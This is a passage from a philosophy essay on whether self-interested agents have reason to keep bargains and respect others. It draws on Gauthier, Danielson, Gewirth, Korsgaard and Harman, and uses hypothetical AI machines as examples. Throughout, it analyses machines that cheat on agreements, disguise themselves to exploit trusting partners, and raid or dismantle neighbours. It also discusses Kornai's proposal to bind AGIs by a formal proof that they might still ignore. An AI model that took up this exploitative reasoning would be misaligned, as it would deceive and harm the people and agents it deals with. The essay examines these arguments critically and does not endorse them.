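Even if the two machines have agreed on fair terms, each still has to decide whether to keep them when it could gain more by cheating. Gauthier distinguishes two kinds of agent. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever will bring it the most, given what it expects others to do, so it cheats. A constrained maximiser cooperates with others who are disposed to cooperate, even when cheating would bring it more, but it cheats if it expects the other side to cheat.

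A constrained maximiser acts on what Gauthier calls a joint strategy, a plan with a part in it for everyone. Sugden, in *On David Gauthier’s Theories of Coordination and Cooperation* (2016), uses an example from football to show how this differs from ordinary maximising. One player must choose whether to pass left or right at the same instant as his teammate chooses which way to run. They have a 10 per cent chance of scoring if both choose left, an 11 per cent chance if both choose right, and no chance otherwise. Their coach tells them both to go right. One player objects that right is only a good choice if his teammate goes right, and that the coach hasn't given his teammate a reason to do so either. The player is asking what he should do given what his teammate will do, while the coach was telling them what they should do together.

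The footballers want the same thing, so neither has any reason to abandon the plan once he expects the other to follow it. In a prisoner's dilemma both players do have such a reason. Gauthier's solution is to go back a step and ask what sort of agent it would pay to be. In his version of the game, exploiting someone pays 1, mutual cooperation pays 2/3, failing to cooperate pays 1/3, and the victim of a cheat gets 0. The order is the same as with the containers. Agents are "translucent", which means that others can see what they are like, but not perfectly. Three numbers then decide the matter:

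- *r* is the share of constrained maximisers in the population.
- *p* is the chance that two constrained maximisers who meet will recognise each other and cooperate.
- *q* is the chance that a constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward one will mistake it for a cooperator and get exploited.

Everyone can expect at least 1/3 from a meeting, unless a cheat takes them in. Constrained maximisers gain an extra 1/3 whenever they manage to cooperate with each other, and lose 1/3 whenever a cheat fools them. On average they get

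1/3 + *rp*/3 − (1 − *r*)*q*/3

Straightforward maximisers gain only when they fool a constrained maximiser, which brings them an extra 2/3. On average they get

1/3 + 2*rq*/3

If we subtract 1/3 from both and multiply by 3, constraint pays when *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* is greater than 2*rq*. Collecting the terms in *q* gives *rp* > (1 + *r*)*q*, or

*p*/*q* > (*r* + 1)/*r*

Suppose half the population are constrained maximisers. Then (*r* + 1)/*r* is 3, so they do better than the cheats only if they are more than three times as likely to cooperate with each other (*p*) as to be exploited by a cheat (*q*). If *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, the ratio is 4, and constrained maximisers average 0.433 against 0.4 for the cheats. If they are slightly worse at spotting cheats and *q* rises to 0.3, the ratio falls to about 2.7, and the cheats average 0.433 against 0.417 for the constrained maximisers.

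Rearranging the same condition shows that *r*, the share of constrained maximisers in the population, must be greater than *q*/(*p* − *q*). If *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, they must make up more than a third of the population, and if *q* is 0.3, more than 60 per cent. If agents copy whoever is doing best, a population that starts above this threshold will move towards constraint, while starting below it leads to more cheating.

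Gauthier accepts that constraint wouldn't benefit an agent in a "world of Fooles". As Sugden notes, Gauthier proved only that it benefits agents when they can read each other's dispositions well enough and enough of them are already constrained. He then argued informally that human beings are in roughly this situation. That may be true in a decent society, but the argument gives the first constrained maximiser in a bad society no reason to differ from everyone else, so not every rational agent has a reason to follow the norm.

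Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refined the calculation to allow for accidental exploitation, but found a deeper fault in it. Because the argument treats *r* as fixed, it applies only to a single agent choosing how to live among others who simply follow their rules. If everyone is choosing at once, each agent has to guess what the rest will do. Universal constraint and universal cheating can both be stable, and agents can't use the formula to work out which to expect.

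### Is it rational to act on a rational disposition?

Suppose the pi machine fits itself with a device that will destroy both plots of land if anyone attacks. This might be wise, because the device will probably never go off. But if the neighbour attacks anyway, setting it off achieves nothing and destroys everything the pi machine has. So it can be rational to acquire a disposition even if it isn't rational to act on it. The same seems true of promises. By midnight, the neighbour has already decided to fill its container because of the constrained maximiser's reputation, and the constrained maximiser will gain nothing more by filling its own.

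Gauthier replies that we should judge an act by the disposition behind it. If the disposition that benefits the agent most includes filling the container, then filling it is rational, even though the agent would have gained more this time by leaving it empty. The exploding device makes this hard to accept, because most of us would say that it was clever to fit the device but mad to set it off.

Whether it is rational to keep a bargain when one could gain by cheating may matter less for machines, because a machine that has made itself unable to cheat will keep its side either way. But this works only if the machine can bind itself and the other party can see that it has. A machine that can rewrite itself once can do so again and undo the commitment, and a party that knows this will not keep its own side. Bostrom suggests that an agent might adopt promise-keeping as a final goal. This avoids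 the puzzle in a different way, because such an agent wants to keep its word and does not have to restrain itself.

Another difficulty is that most of us never negotiated the rules of morality. Ronald Dworkin objected in 1975 that a hypothetical agreement isn't an agreement at all. Contractarians usually answer that the contract is a thought experiment for finding out what rationality requires. But by the argument from translucency, I have reason to be the sort of agent that my actual partners will deal with. If they reward people who follow local custom, I have reason to follow it, even if ideal bargainers would have chosen something else. *Morals by Convention* accepts this consequence and gives up universal rules to keep the link between morality and self-interest, concluding that turning the other cheek can be as rational in one society as an eye for an eye is in another.

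### The cost of a disguise

Gauthier's calculation compares being constrained with being an ordinary cheat. The knave could also cheat while taking trouble to look honest. With half the population constrained, *p* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.2, honest agents average 0.433. A lone cheat whose disguise works three times in ten instead of two also averages 0.433. With any better disguise, the cheat does better than they do, as long as the gain from the disguise outweighs the trouble of maintaining it.

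Gauthier hoped that people are translucent enough for this not to pay. People do blush, gossip and remember. Constrained maximisers also have every reason to get better at spotting cheats, but the cheats have just as much reason to get better at hiding, so no particular value of *q* will last. It will depend on who is dealing with whom. The same agent might have good reason to be honest with a shrewd partner and none to be honest with a gullible one, which is close to the opposite of what most people think morality requires. (Software agents that can read each other's code would be far more transparent than humans, at least to those able to understand what they read.)

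### Does the proviso smuggle morality in?

Another objection is that the Lockean proviso is a moral principle Gauthier had no right to assume. Contractarians face a dilemma here, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. If they need a moral rule to make the starting point fair, it is unclear what the agreement adds. If they put no limits on the starting point, the strong will get their way, and the result is what Rawls called "to each according to his threat advantage".

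Some contractarians reply that fair starting conditions follow from rationality itself. For example, equally rational parties may have to see themselves as symmetrically placed. John Thrasher argued in 2014 that symmetry is a substantial assumption that contractarians aren't entitled to make, and Johanna Thoma defended assumptions of this kind in 2015. The raid on the paperclip machine suggests that Thrasher is right, because the two machines can reason equally well even if only one of them can raid effectively.

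The other defence is that the proviso is good strategy. An agent with a firm policy of never rewarding raids gives others less reason to raid it, much as a government that never pays ransoms hopes to discourage kidnappers. This is a better argument because it appeals only to self-interest. But the raider can also adopt a policy of never accepting less than 75. If both stick to their policies, they will never build the plant, and rationality alone doesn't determine which of them should back down. The raider has the advantage because it loses less by waiting, since it still gets 50 a year. Agents of similar strength would probably both choose the proviso. Where one is much stronger, the proviso needs some support from outside the bargain. Agents with nothing to offer are left out of the bargaining altogether.

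### Danielson's moral robots

In *Artificial Morality* (1992), the Canadian philosopher Peter Danielson tested strategies of this kind by writing them as computer programs. He entered these "moral robots" in a tournament of games such as the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, and they did better than their amoral competitors. (In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. Each wants the other to swerve, and the worst outcome is that neither does.) Programs suit the question because their dispositions are written down, so there is no doubt that a program can refrain from cheating, and other programs can test its principles or copy them.

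Danielson agreed with Gauthier that rational choice has room for moral constraint, but his programs also show that pursuing profit can mean exploiting those who cooperate unconditionally. A conditional cooperator cooperates with anyone who will cooperate with it. A reciprocal cooperator cooperates only when the other player's cooperation depends on its own. The two behave identically towards cheats and towards each other. But when they meet a program that cooperates with everybody, the conditional cooperator gets 2/3 with Gauthier's payoffs, while the reciprocal cooperator exploits the program and gets 1.

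If the right disposition is the one that benefits an agent most, then we should prefer a disposition that exploits trusting agents wherever they are common. Gauthier's constrained maximiser would not exploit them, but his argument gives it no reason to hold back. Danielson follows his chapter on reciprocal cooperation with one called "A Moral Monster?"

The results don't overturn the standard analysis of the prisoner's dilemma, because programs that can examine one another before they move are playing a different game from two machines with sealed containers. Each program's choice can depend on what the other is like, so a program that cheats may immediately lose the other's cooperation. Whether real agents are more like the programs or the machines depends on how large *p* and *q* are. An encyclopedia article, also called *Artificial Morality*, says that Danielson expected in his early work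 that ethics would produce cooperation in a single round, which is impossible according to game theory, and that later work by Ken Binmore and Brian Skyrms lowered these expectations.

### Gauthier's later view

Gauthier eventually stopped trying to show that agents benefit from constraining their pursuit of self-interest. *Rational Deliberation*, a review of his selected writings in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, reports that in his late essays he calls the orthodox theory of rational choice mistaken and proposes to replace it with one based on cooperation and Pareto-optimality. On this theory, it is rational not to confess in the prisoner's dilemma. In a 2013 paper, the parties are "rational cooperators" rather than maximisers who restrain themselves, and they look for an outcome that leaves none of the benefits of cooperation unclaimed.

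The rule for dividing those benefits changed much less. Gauthier now expresses each party's gain from cooperation as a fraction of the most it could have gained, and chooses the outcome that makes the smallest fraction as large as possible. He calls this maximin proportionate gain. When the machines bargain from (0, 0), each party's proportionate gain is 1 minus its relative concession, so they get 50 and 20 as before.

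The new theory avoids the puzzle about dispositions because it treats keeping the agreement as rational in itself. Gauthier insists that he hasn't given the parties any motive besides self-interest. But the Foole wanted to know what he would gain by keeping his word, and he can reply that he doesn't mind being irrational in Gauthier's new sense if it gets him a kingdom. The paperclip machine could give the same reply about its empty container, since it got the iron it wanted and gave nothing for it. To show that it has made a mistake by its own standards, we would need to show that its cheating contradicts something it is already committed to as an agent with goals.

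## Morality derived from what every agent must claim for itself

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth thought he could show the Foole such a contradiction. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), he argued that anyone who acts must claim certain rights and can't consistently deny them to others.

Like Gauthier, Gewirth starts from an agent's interest in reaching its own goals. But Gauthier's bargain gives an agent reason to respect others only while they can benefit or threaten it. Gewirth appeals instead to self-contradiction, which doesn't depend on how strong the agent is. If he is right, a man who takes a kingdom by violence has made a logical mistake even if his plan works and nobody is left to punish him.

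### Gewirth's argument

Hume is also famous for the point that we can't derive an "ought" from an "is". The fact that agents need freedom doesn't by itself show that anyone ought to leave them free. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*, Gewirth avoids this problem by arguing from inside the agent's own point of view. He asks what an agent must accept simply because it acts, and calls this the "dialectically necessary method". The pi machine would have to reason as follows:

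1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. I regard that purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
4. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
5. So I must hold that others ought not to take them from me, which means claiming a right to them.
6. I claim this right simply because I am an agent with purposes.
7. So I must accept that every agent has the same right.

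"Good" in step 2 means only worth pursuing by whatever standard the agent uses. A burglar regards a burglary as good in this sense, and the pi machine regards calculating the next decimal as good.

Freedom is an agent's control over what it does through its own unforced choice. Violence, coercion and deception can all take that control away. Well-being has three levels. The basic level includes life, health, food and shelter. The next level covers whatever preserves an agent's abilities, such as not being robbed, slandered or let down by broken promises. The highest covers whatever expands those abilities, such as education, wealth and self-esteem.

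Step 3 is a stronger claim than instrumental convergence, because it concerns what agents need for every purpose, not just what helps with most purposes. This is plausible at the basic level, since even an agent that wants to destroy itself has to stay in working order until it has done so. The higher levels look more like a list of human needs, since the pi machine could probably calculate without self-esteem.

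The conclusion is Gewirth's Principle of Generic Consistency, which requires every agent to respect the freedom and well-being of those its actions affect as well as its own. This includes helping people who can't secure these goods for themselves, if the agent can do so without a comparable loss. When rights conflict, the one more necessary for action takes priority, so I must save a drowning child even if it ruins my clothes, whereas Gauthier's proviso would let me walk past.

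Gewirth proves only that every rational agent must think that agents have rights, not that they actually have them. He believes this makes no practical difference, because a rational agent ought to do whatever it must logically accept that it ought to do. He calls the claim in step 5 "prudential" because the agent makes it to protect its own interests. It becomes moral only when the agent extends it to everyone in step 7. His critics have mostly attacked the move from needing something to having a right to it, and the move from one agent's reason to everyone's.

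### From "I need this" to "I have a right to it"

Bernard Williams attacked the argument in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). He agreed that if being an agent were enough to give me a right, it would give everyone else the same right. He thought the mistake comes earlier, when I first claim the right. I don't want others to take away my freedom, and I couldn't rationally accept a rule that allowed them to. But I don't have to make a rule forbidding it either, because I can simply resist without having any rule on the matter.

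Gewirth's most thorough defender is the legal philosopher Deryck Beyleveld, whose *The Dialectical Necessity of Morality* (1991) reconstructs the argument and tests it against every published criticism. Beyleveld's *Williams' False Dilemma* goes through Williams's objections one at a time. Beyleveld responds to the suggestion that we can do without a rule by arguing that I can take only four positions on someone interfering with my freedom against my will: they must do it, they have a right to do it, they must not do it, or it is neither permitted nor forbidden. The first two would require me to want the interference. The last would allow me not to oppose it, but as an agent I have to oppose it, so I must hold that it is forbidden.

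This doesn't follow, because what I ought to do about an attack doesn't determine what my attacker ought to do. In chess, White ought to defend her king because she wants to win, but she doesn't contradict herself by thinking that Black is allowed to attack it. Chess players have agreed to be attacked, but a soldier who has made no such agreement can also defend a bridge with his life without thinking that the enemy soldiers are doing wrong.

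Williams also objected that if wanting my freedom gave me a right to it, then wanting my projects to succeed would give me a right to their success. Beyleveld has a good answer, which is that Gewirth's argument depends on what agents need, and agents sometimes don't want what they need. The pi machine needs its freedom for any purpose it might have, so it ought to protect that freedom, but it doesn't need any particular project to succeed in the same way. This answer avoids the absurd right to success but doesn't bring us any closer to a right to freedom. The pi machine needs its neighbour to leave it alone, and a thick enough wall would meet that need just as well as a duty on the neighbour.

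Gewirth defends step 5 by arguing that if I ought to do something, then by the same standard I ought to have the means to do it. I ought to protect my freedom, and I can't if you take it away, so you ought not to take it away. Beyleveld explains that this "ought" means the paperclip machine ought not to interfere if the pi machine is to achieve its purposes. He grants that it doesn't follow that the paperclip machine ought to hold back for the sake of its own purposes.

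In *After Virtue*, Alasdair MacIntyre attacked the idea of natural rights. Church Life Journal's *The Fractured Metaphysics of Protests* quotes his observation that Hebrew, Greek, Latin and Arabic had no expression for "a right" before about 1400, and that Japanese still had none in the mid-nineteenth century. He admits that such rights might have existed without anyone being able to know about them. But he thinks they plainly do not exist, and that believing in them "is one with belief in witches and in unicorns."

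Gewirth can reply that people are often committed to things they have never put into words. Anyone who accepts that you can always add one to a number is committed to there being no largest number, even if they have never thought about it. *If You Can Understand This Essay, Then You Have Moral Rights* describes first taking MacIntyre's objections to be decisive and later deciding that they were aimed at the wrong target. *Natural Rights and Human Vulnerability* (2002) responds that MacIntyre's own ethics may need something like human rights to protect vulnerable people. That would be a good reason to want such rights, but it wouldn't show that every agent must claim them. MacIntyre's history doesn't refute Gewirth. If it is accurate, though, people made plans and fought off their enemies for thousands of years without the concept of a right, which fits Williams's view that an agent can resist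 interference without appealing to a rule.

### From my reason to everyone's

Suppose the pi machine does say that the paperclip machine ought not to raid it, meaning that the pi machine's purposes require this. It must then accept that, by the standard of the paperclip machine's purposes, it ought not to raid the paperclip machine. It can accept this and keep raiding, because it doesn't act by that standard. Williams similarly said that one agent's reasons are not in themselves reasons for anyone else to do anything.

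The pi machine might instead mean that its neighbour is obligated to leave it alone, whatever the neighbour wants. Extending that claim to everyone would produce a real moral principle, but the machine's own needs don't entitle it to claim so much. Gewirth seems to need the weaker claim to reach step 5 and the stronger one to get from step 5 to step 7.

One of Beyleveld's two arguments on this point concerns step 6, which says that I claim the right simply because I am an agent. The paperclip machine might claim rights on a narrower ground, such as making paperclips. It would then have to accept that it would have no rights if it made staples. But the earlier steps apply to anything with a purpose, so it would still have to claim the same rights if it made staples. This argument works well against someone who claims rights for themselves and denies them to others, but it has no force against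 an agent that never claimed any.

The other argument, which Beyleveld first put forward in *Williams’ False Dilemma*, is meant to cover that case. He imagines two agents, Albert and Brenda. Albert must accept that he ought to defend his freedom unless he is willing to lose it, so whether he should defend it is up to him alone. He must also accept that this is so because he is an agent, which means the same is true of Brenda. So Albert has to recognise her will as the supreme authority over what happens to her. If he takes away her freedom against her will, he treats his own will as the authority and contradicts himself.

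Beyleveld considers an objection based on a 1975 paper by Colin Davies. If an earthquake left Brenda unable to defend her freedom, Albert would stop thinking that she ought to defend it, because nobody ought to do the impossible. According to the objection, he could think the same if his own attack left her unable to defend it. Beyleveld answers that Albert wills the attack, so he would have to hold that her authority over herself depends on his consent.

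I don't think this gives Albert a reason to leave Brenda free to act. He has accepted that only she decides whether she ought to defend her freedom, but that is a claim about her reasons, not his. In chess, White can agree that only Black decides how to defend Black's king and still attack it.

Williams saw a general dilemma here. Gewirth starts from real agents with their own purposes, whose reasons don't carry over to anyone else. Kant, as Williams reads him, gets reasons that everyone shares, but only by thinking of each person as "a rational agent and no more", and no such being exists. Beyleveld replies that we don't have to choose, because I can't think of myself as this particular agent without also thinking of myself as *an* agent. Besides, Gewirth's principle requires me to give equal weight only to what every agent needs, so I am free to spend my life on my own projects. This is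 a fair answer to the worry that an impartial morality would leave no room for a life of one's own. But I can know that I am one agent among many and still care only about my own purposes.

Beyleveld (2011), in *The Principle of Generic Consistency as the Supreme Principle of Human Rights*, acknowledges that Gewirth's claim has met with "widespread scepticism" and defends a weaker one. He argues that if the first stage of the argument is sound, anyone who believes that human beings are equal in dignity and rights must interpret those rights in line with Gewirth's principle. This could be useful to a court that already has to apply human rights law, but it gives the paperclip machine no reason to follow the principle, because the machine doesn't believe in human rights.

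### What the computer checked

The philosopher Kai Nielsen was sure that Gewirth's central claim "just has to be wrong" and that the remaining task was to find out where (quoted in Kornai, 2014, *Bounding the impact of AGI*). That search has since become easier. In *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) translated the argument into formal logic and used a program called Isabelle/HOL to check every step. They wanted to show that computers can handle an ethical theory this complicated, not to defend Gewirth. An ordinary laptop can now verify the whole proof in under a second.

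They proved that, given their premises, the following holds from every agent's standpoint: every agent has a right to its freedom and well-being. A second program confirmed that the premises don't contradict one another. So anyone who rejects the conclusion of this version has to reject a premise or a definition. The main premises, in plain English, are these:

| Premise | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
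| An agent regards whatever it acts for as good | Gewirth |
| If an agent needs something for a good purpose, that thing is also good for it | Gewirth |
| Every agent needs freedom and well-being for every purpose | Gewirth |
| Anything that is an agent is essentially an agent | Added |
| If something is possible, and is good for an agent by definition, it ought to be the case | Added |
| If something ought to be the case, it ought to be possible | Added, close to Gewirth's wording |
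| Something is impossible exactly when someone is interfering with it | Added |

They also assume that everyone could have freedom and well-being and that everyone could lack them, because in their logic nothing impossible or inevitable can be obligatory. They define a right to something as an obligation that nobody interfere with it.

The argument depends mainly on the premise that turns "good for an agent" into "ought to be the case". In *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, which gives the full proof, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller explain that this premise stands for the intuitive idea of seeking the good, and that it is the weakest they could find that makes the argument valid. They describe the resulting obligation as instrumental, which suggests that it serves the agent's purposes. But the formula cannot specify whose purposes those are, so the obligation it states is not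 relative to any agent.

The premise also covers every agent and holds from every agent's standpoint. So even from the pi machine's standpoint, whatever is good by definition for the paperclip machine already ought to be the case. Williams denied exactly this. An egoist would accept the premise only with a qualification such as "as far as that agent's own purposes are concerned", and could then, like the pi machine, accept its neighbour's standard and go on raiding. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller are right that their proof gets from "I" to "everyone" by logic alone, which is possible because the premise is already about everyone.

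The premise about interference is also odd, because it implies that if a drought makes it impossible for a farmer to stay healthy, someone must be interfering with the farmer. The proof uses this premise to get from "it ought to be possible for me to have my freedom" to "nobody ought to interfere with it". Gewirth's defenders might find a more natural premise for that step, but they would still need the premise about goodness or something like it.

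### Binding machines by proof

Kornai wanted to use Gewirth's principle to make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe. By AGI he means artificial agents at least as autonomous and rational as humans. He estimated that a machine able to destroy humanity should make no more than one error in 10⁶⁴ logical operations. No physical lock comes close to that standard, but some mathematical proofs might. An AGI can't square the circle with ruler and compass, however clever it is, and Kornai hoped to bind AGIs to morality in the same way. He agrees with Bostrom that intelligence can in principle serve any goal, but thinks an error-free version of Gewirth's argument would override this for any machine able to follow it.

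He wants machines only to avoid interfering with the freedom and well-being of other agents. This is more modest than trying to teach machines human values or tell them what to do in every situation, but he still attaches several conditions.

Gewirth's argument would need a formal proof, which Fuenmayor and Benzmüller produced using their added premises. The machines would also have to recognise humans as agents. Kornai points out that people have often denied their opponents' rights by calling them subhuman, and an AGI might likewise decide that we are mere automata. He suggests building the ability to recognise agents so deeply into AGIs that they wouldn't want to lose it, or proving that every agent ought to have it. A real machine could fail to recognise an agent, but this can't happen in Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's proof, because their premise that agents are essentially agents implies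 that anything that regards itself as an agent counts as one from everyone else's standpoint.

The biggest difficulty is that a machine might understand the proof and still ignore it. Kornai admits that contradicting oneself is only mildly painful and that people live with it all the time. He cites Robert Nozick's remark that someone who doesn't mind being called irrational "can skip away happily". Geometry constrains a machine much more strongly, since squaring the circle is impossible, while agents violate Gewirth's principle every day. At most, the proof could show that the paperclip machine has inconsistent beliefs when it dismantles its neighbour. The machine may have no reason to stop if the inconsistency doesn't reduce the number of paperclips it makes.

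Kornai hopes for a further theorem, which he calls the "son of Lindström" after a well-known result in logic. It would show that no system of reasoning can prove more than its rivals unless it also proves Gewirth's principle. AGIs that rejected the principle would then reason less well than those that accepted it, and would lose out to them in the long run. But even this theorem wouldn't ensure that AGIs obey the principle, because a machine could use the best system of reasoning available, prove the principle in it, and still ignore it when deciding what to do. Such a machine would have all the advantages of being able to prove the principle without the disadvantages of obeying it.

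He also expects powerful AGIs that respect the principle to restrain those that don't. That may be the more realistic hope, but it relies on the balance of power, which Gewirth's argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

In a set of slides, Kornai (2025), in *Ultrafinitism and epistemic limitations*, puts the claim more simply. An agent that admits it can set its own goals, and that it can reason, is bound by Gewirth's principle from then on. He cites Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's proof in support. He notes that developers generally train language models not to admit to having goals of their own, though he thinks it would be easy to change this. (He also says that the models can only reason in a quick, intuitive way, which is no longer true.)

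Making the argument depend on an agent's admission that it has goals seems worse than Gewirth's original starting point, which depends on what the agent does. A machine that schemed for years to get more iron would escape the argument by denying that it had any goals, while a chatbot with no goals could bind itself by saying that it had some.

### Korsgaard and the shmagent

The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard tries to explain why agents should care about contradicting themselves. She looks for the norms in action itself, an approach that Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, calls the "constitutivist strategy". Someone who moves a bishop wherever they like isn't playing chess, because its rules are part of what chess is. Similarly, if some norms are part of what it is to act, nobody can act without being subject to them.

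For Korsgaard, being an agent means constituting oneself as the single author of one's actions, rather than being moved by whichever impulse is strongest. She thinks we can do this only by acting on principles that we could will as laws for everyone, so anything that acts is already committed to Kant's moral law. She also argues that reasons are public by nature, much as the meanings of words are, so I must take your reasons into account once I understand them.

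In *Agency, shmagency* (2006), David Enoch replied by imagining a "shmagent", a being very like an agent but without the aim that supposedly makes something an agent. The shmagent agrees that it can't count as an agent unless it tries to constitute itself, but doesn't see why it should want to be one. Enoch later summarized his objection in *Shmagency Revisited* by saying that the norms built into agency may be as arbitrary as any desire we happen to have. They would matter if we had some independent reason to be agents, just as the rules of chess matter to someone who has a reason to play.

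Korsgaard's defenders reply that agency is inescapable. I can quit a chess game to do something else, but I can't quit agency that way, because doing something else is also acting. Even asking "Why should I be an agent?" is asking for a reason, and weighing reasons is what agents do. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues instead that the nature of agency could give agents binding reasons even if nobody had any reason to be an agent.

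Both replies are reasonable, and it would be strange for a person to ask for reasons while claiming not to care about them. But what the replies can establish depends on how much "agency" requires. The paperclip machine is an agent only in the sense that it pursues a goal. Anything that wants paperclips must be an agent in this sense, but that requires only choosing effective means and not making plans that defeat each other. Korsgaard's kind of agency requires much more, including principles that could be laws for everyone, and the machine can opt out of it at any time. If only her kind counts as agency, the machine is a shmagent, and it can still take its neighbour's iron.

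## Moral relativism and the limits of agreement

A moral relativist would not be surprised that the paperclip machine can opt out of Korsgaard's norms. Relativists think that moral requirements hold only relative to something, such as a group's norms, an agreement or an agent's own values. The term "relativism" covers several claims. Descriptive relativism is the claim that moral codes differ between societies in more than their details. Metaethical relativism is the further claim that no code is privileged, so two people can disagree about an act without either being mistaken. Relativism about reasons is the claim that an "ought" binds only agents who have a suitable motive, or would have one if they knew the facts and thought clearly.

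None of these claims follows from the one before. People once drew very different maps of Africa, but that didn't mean there was no correct map. And if every society had the same moral code, someone who didn't care about it might still have no reason to obey it. So proof that all humans share a morality would refute descriptive relativism but not relativism about reasons.

Harman (1978), in *What Is Moral Relativism?*, points out that Jack ought to drive on the left in England and Mary ought to drive on the right in France. This is no evidence for relativism, because both are subject to the same demand to drive on the side that law and custom prescribe. Two people have different moralities in the relativist's sense only if no deeper moral demand on both of them explains why they ought to act differently, given their situations. This definition allows for some demands that apply to everyone.

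### Harman's agreement

The American philosopher Gilbert Harman had already argued for relativism about reasons in "Moral Relativism Defended" (1975), which later appeared in Spanish as *Una defensa del relativismo moral* (Harman, 2015). Like Gauthier, he starts from bargaining. People with different interests and unequal power form conditional intentions, such as "I'll leave your goats alone if you leave mine alone." They adjust these intentions to one another, mostly without discussion, until they reach terms they can all accept. An agreement exists as long as each member of the group intends to keep to the terms on the understanding that the others do too, even if nobody signed anything or remembers agreeing. The members of an orchestra, for example, have such an understanding, though they would find it hard to write down.

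Harman then argues that certain moral judgments, which he calls inner judgments, make sense only relative to an agreement, just as "That dog is large" makes sense only relative to some class of dogs. These are judgments that someone ought or ought not to do something, or that it was right or wrong of them to do it. His thesis doesn't cover judgments that a person is evil or an institution unjust, and he leaves open whether some moralities are objectively better than others.

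Harman's main example is of intelligent beings from outer space who land here and care nothing for human life or happiness. The fact that an action would hurt us gives them no reason to avoid it. We would resist them and consider them terrible enemies, but Harman finds it odd to say that they ought not to attack us, or that attacking us would be wrong of them. He says the same of a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, who grew up honouring the "family" and despising everyone else. This man is on his way to kill a bank manager. We might give him a reason to stop by pointing out that the police could catch him, but if we told him that killing is wrong, he would laugh. We can say that he ought to go in by the back door, because that is advice about how to get what he wants. We can also say that it is terrible that such people exist. But according to Harman, we misuse the word "ought"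 if we say that he morally ought not to kill the manager.

On this view a moral "ought" has four parts, which Harman writes as

Ought(*A*, *D*, *C*, *M*)

To say that agent *A* ought to do *D* means roughly that, given the considerations *C* and *A*'s motivating attitudes *M*, the best reasons support *A*'s doing *D*. We seldom mention *M* because we assume that the agent and our listeners share these attitudes with us. They become apparent when a spy tells the friend who has found him out, "As a citizen you ought to turn me in, but I hope you won't."

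The linguistic evidence for this is thin. Harman thinks "It was wrong of Hitler to order the extermination of the Jews" sounds too weak because Hitler was beyond the reach of our moral considerations. He compares Stalin, who also killed millions. If we imagine a Stalin who agonised over the killings and thought the alternative was worse, it no longer sounds odd to say that he ought not to have done it. But many people would say the same of Hitler without noticing anything odd. Foot's example of the rude guest also shows that a rule can apply to someone who has no reason to follow it, so perhaps the visitors do wrong but have no reason to care. The choice between Foot's description and Harman's matters little for a universal morality based on self-interest, because on either one the visitors have no reason to leave us alone.

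### Why harming is worse than not helping

Harman's better evidence that morality comes from a bargain is that most people think the duty not to harm is much stronger than the duty to help. They accept that a doctor has a duty to help as many patients as possible, but think the doctor must not cut up one patient to save five others who need organs. This is hard to explain if morality comes from sympathy, since sympathy would lead us to save the five.

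Harman's explanation is that the parties to the agreement have unequal power and resources. Rich and poor, strong and weak, all benefit if everyone tries not to harm others. But if a rule required everyone to do as much as possible for those in need, the rich and strong would give most of the help and get little back. So they will hold out for a weaker rule, and the likely compromise is a strict rule against harm and a modest duty to help. Harman offers this to explain what we think, not to defend it.

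Harman's explanation is good, and he says it is the only one he knows, but there is at least one other. It is much easier to avoid harming a million people than to help them, so even people with equal power might make the rule against harm stricter than the duty of aid. Harman's explanation also has an awkward consequence. If the strong accept the rule against harm because the weak can hurt them too, then someone whom nobody could hurt would have no more reason to accept it than the rich have to accept a strong duty of aid.

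### Where Harman and the universalist part

In a later piece, *Relativism Truth and Testing*, Harman describes Martians who are invulnerable to all our weapons and have no reason to refrain from harming us. Their invulnerability matters because the visitors in the 1975 paper are merely indifferent to us. If we could fight back, Waser or Hall would say that those visitors do have a reason to leave us alone, since war uses up resources. Harman can accept that, but he would call it prudence, like the advice about the back door, until the visitors and the humans had each formed the intention to keep the peace as long as the other side did. The visitors would then be parties to an agreement, and we could tell them what they ought to do.

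So Harman and the self-interested universalist agree about a great deal. Both think that reasons depend on an agent's aims, and that self-interest leads people to bargain their way to moral rules. Harman's argument of 1978 shows where they separate. It has two assumptions:

1. A moral demand applies to people only if they accept it, or fail to accept it only because of ignorance, faulty reasoning or some other defect that isn't itself moral.
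2. Two people can accept different moral demands, all the way down, without either of them suffering from such a defect.

The universalist can accept the first assumption, which even helps because it means that a knave who has miscalculated is still bound. The dispute is over the second assumption. If every agent that reasoned well would see that it does best by following the same norms, anyone who rejected them would have made a mistake, and Harman's relativism would be false. Harman doesn't prove otherwise. He is "inclined to suppose" that some professional criminals see no objection to killing for gain and are neither ignorant nor confused, and he thinks that neither philosophy nor psychology has produced a strong case against the second assumption. One could argue that human criminals have miscalculated, since many of them end up in prison, but it is hard to see what mistake invulnerable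 Martians would be making.

Kantians reject an earlier step in Harman's argument. They think reason alone can motivate an agent, whatever the agent wants. Harman sets this view aside without arguing against it, so he gives anyone persuaded by Gewirth or Korsgaard no reason to change their mind.

Harman gives up one of the four claims in Brink's puzzle, that moral requirements apply to agents whatever their aims. This also gives him an easy answer to the Foole. He takes agreeing to mean intending to do one's part, so people who have really agreed are already motivated to do it. Someone who only pretended to agree may or may not have a reason to be honest. Gauthier would have counted that as a failure, but Harman is content to leave such people outside the agreement.

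This has a drawback, which Harman illustrates with two imaginary societies that practise hereditary slavery. In one, the shared morality contains principles that condemn slavery, but a myth that the slaves are subhuman hides the conflict. We can tell these slave owners that they ought to free their slaves, because this follows from principles they already accept. In the other society, the shared morality contains nothing against slavery. We can call that society unjust, but we can't say that it is wrong of its members to own slaves. Harman thinks such a society is unlikely, since treating people differently because of their birth is arbitrary, and people feel some pressure to make their attitudes coherent. But he admits that habit and the owners' desires might outweigh this pressure.

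### Street's coherent Caligula

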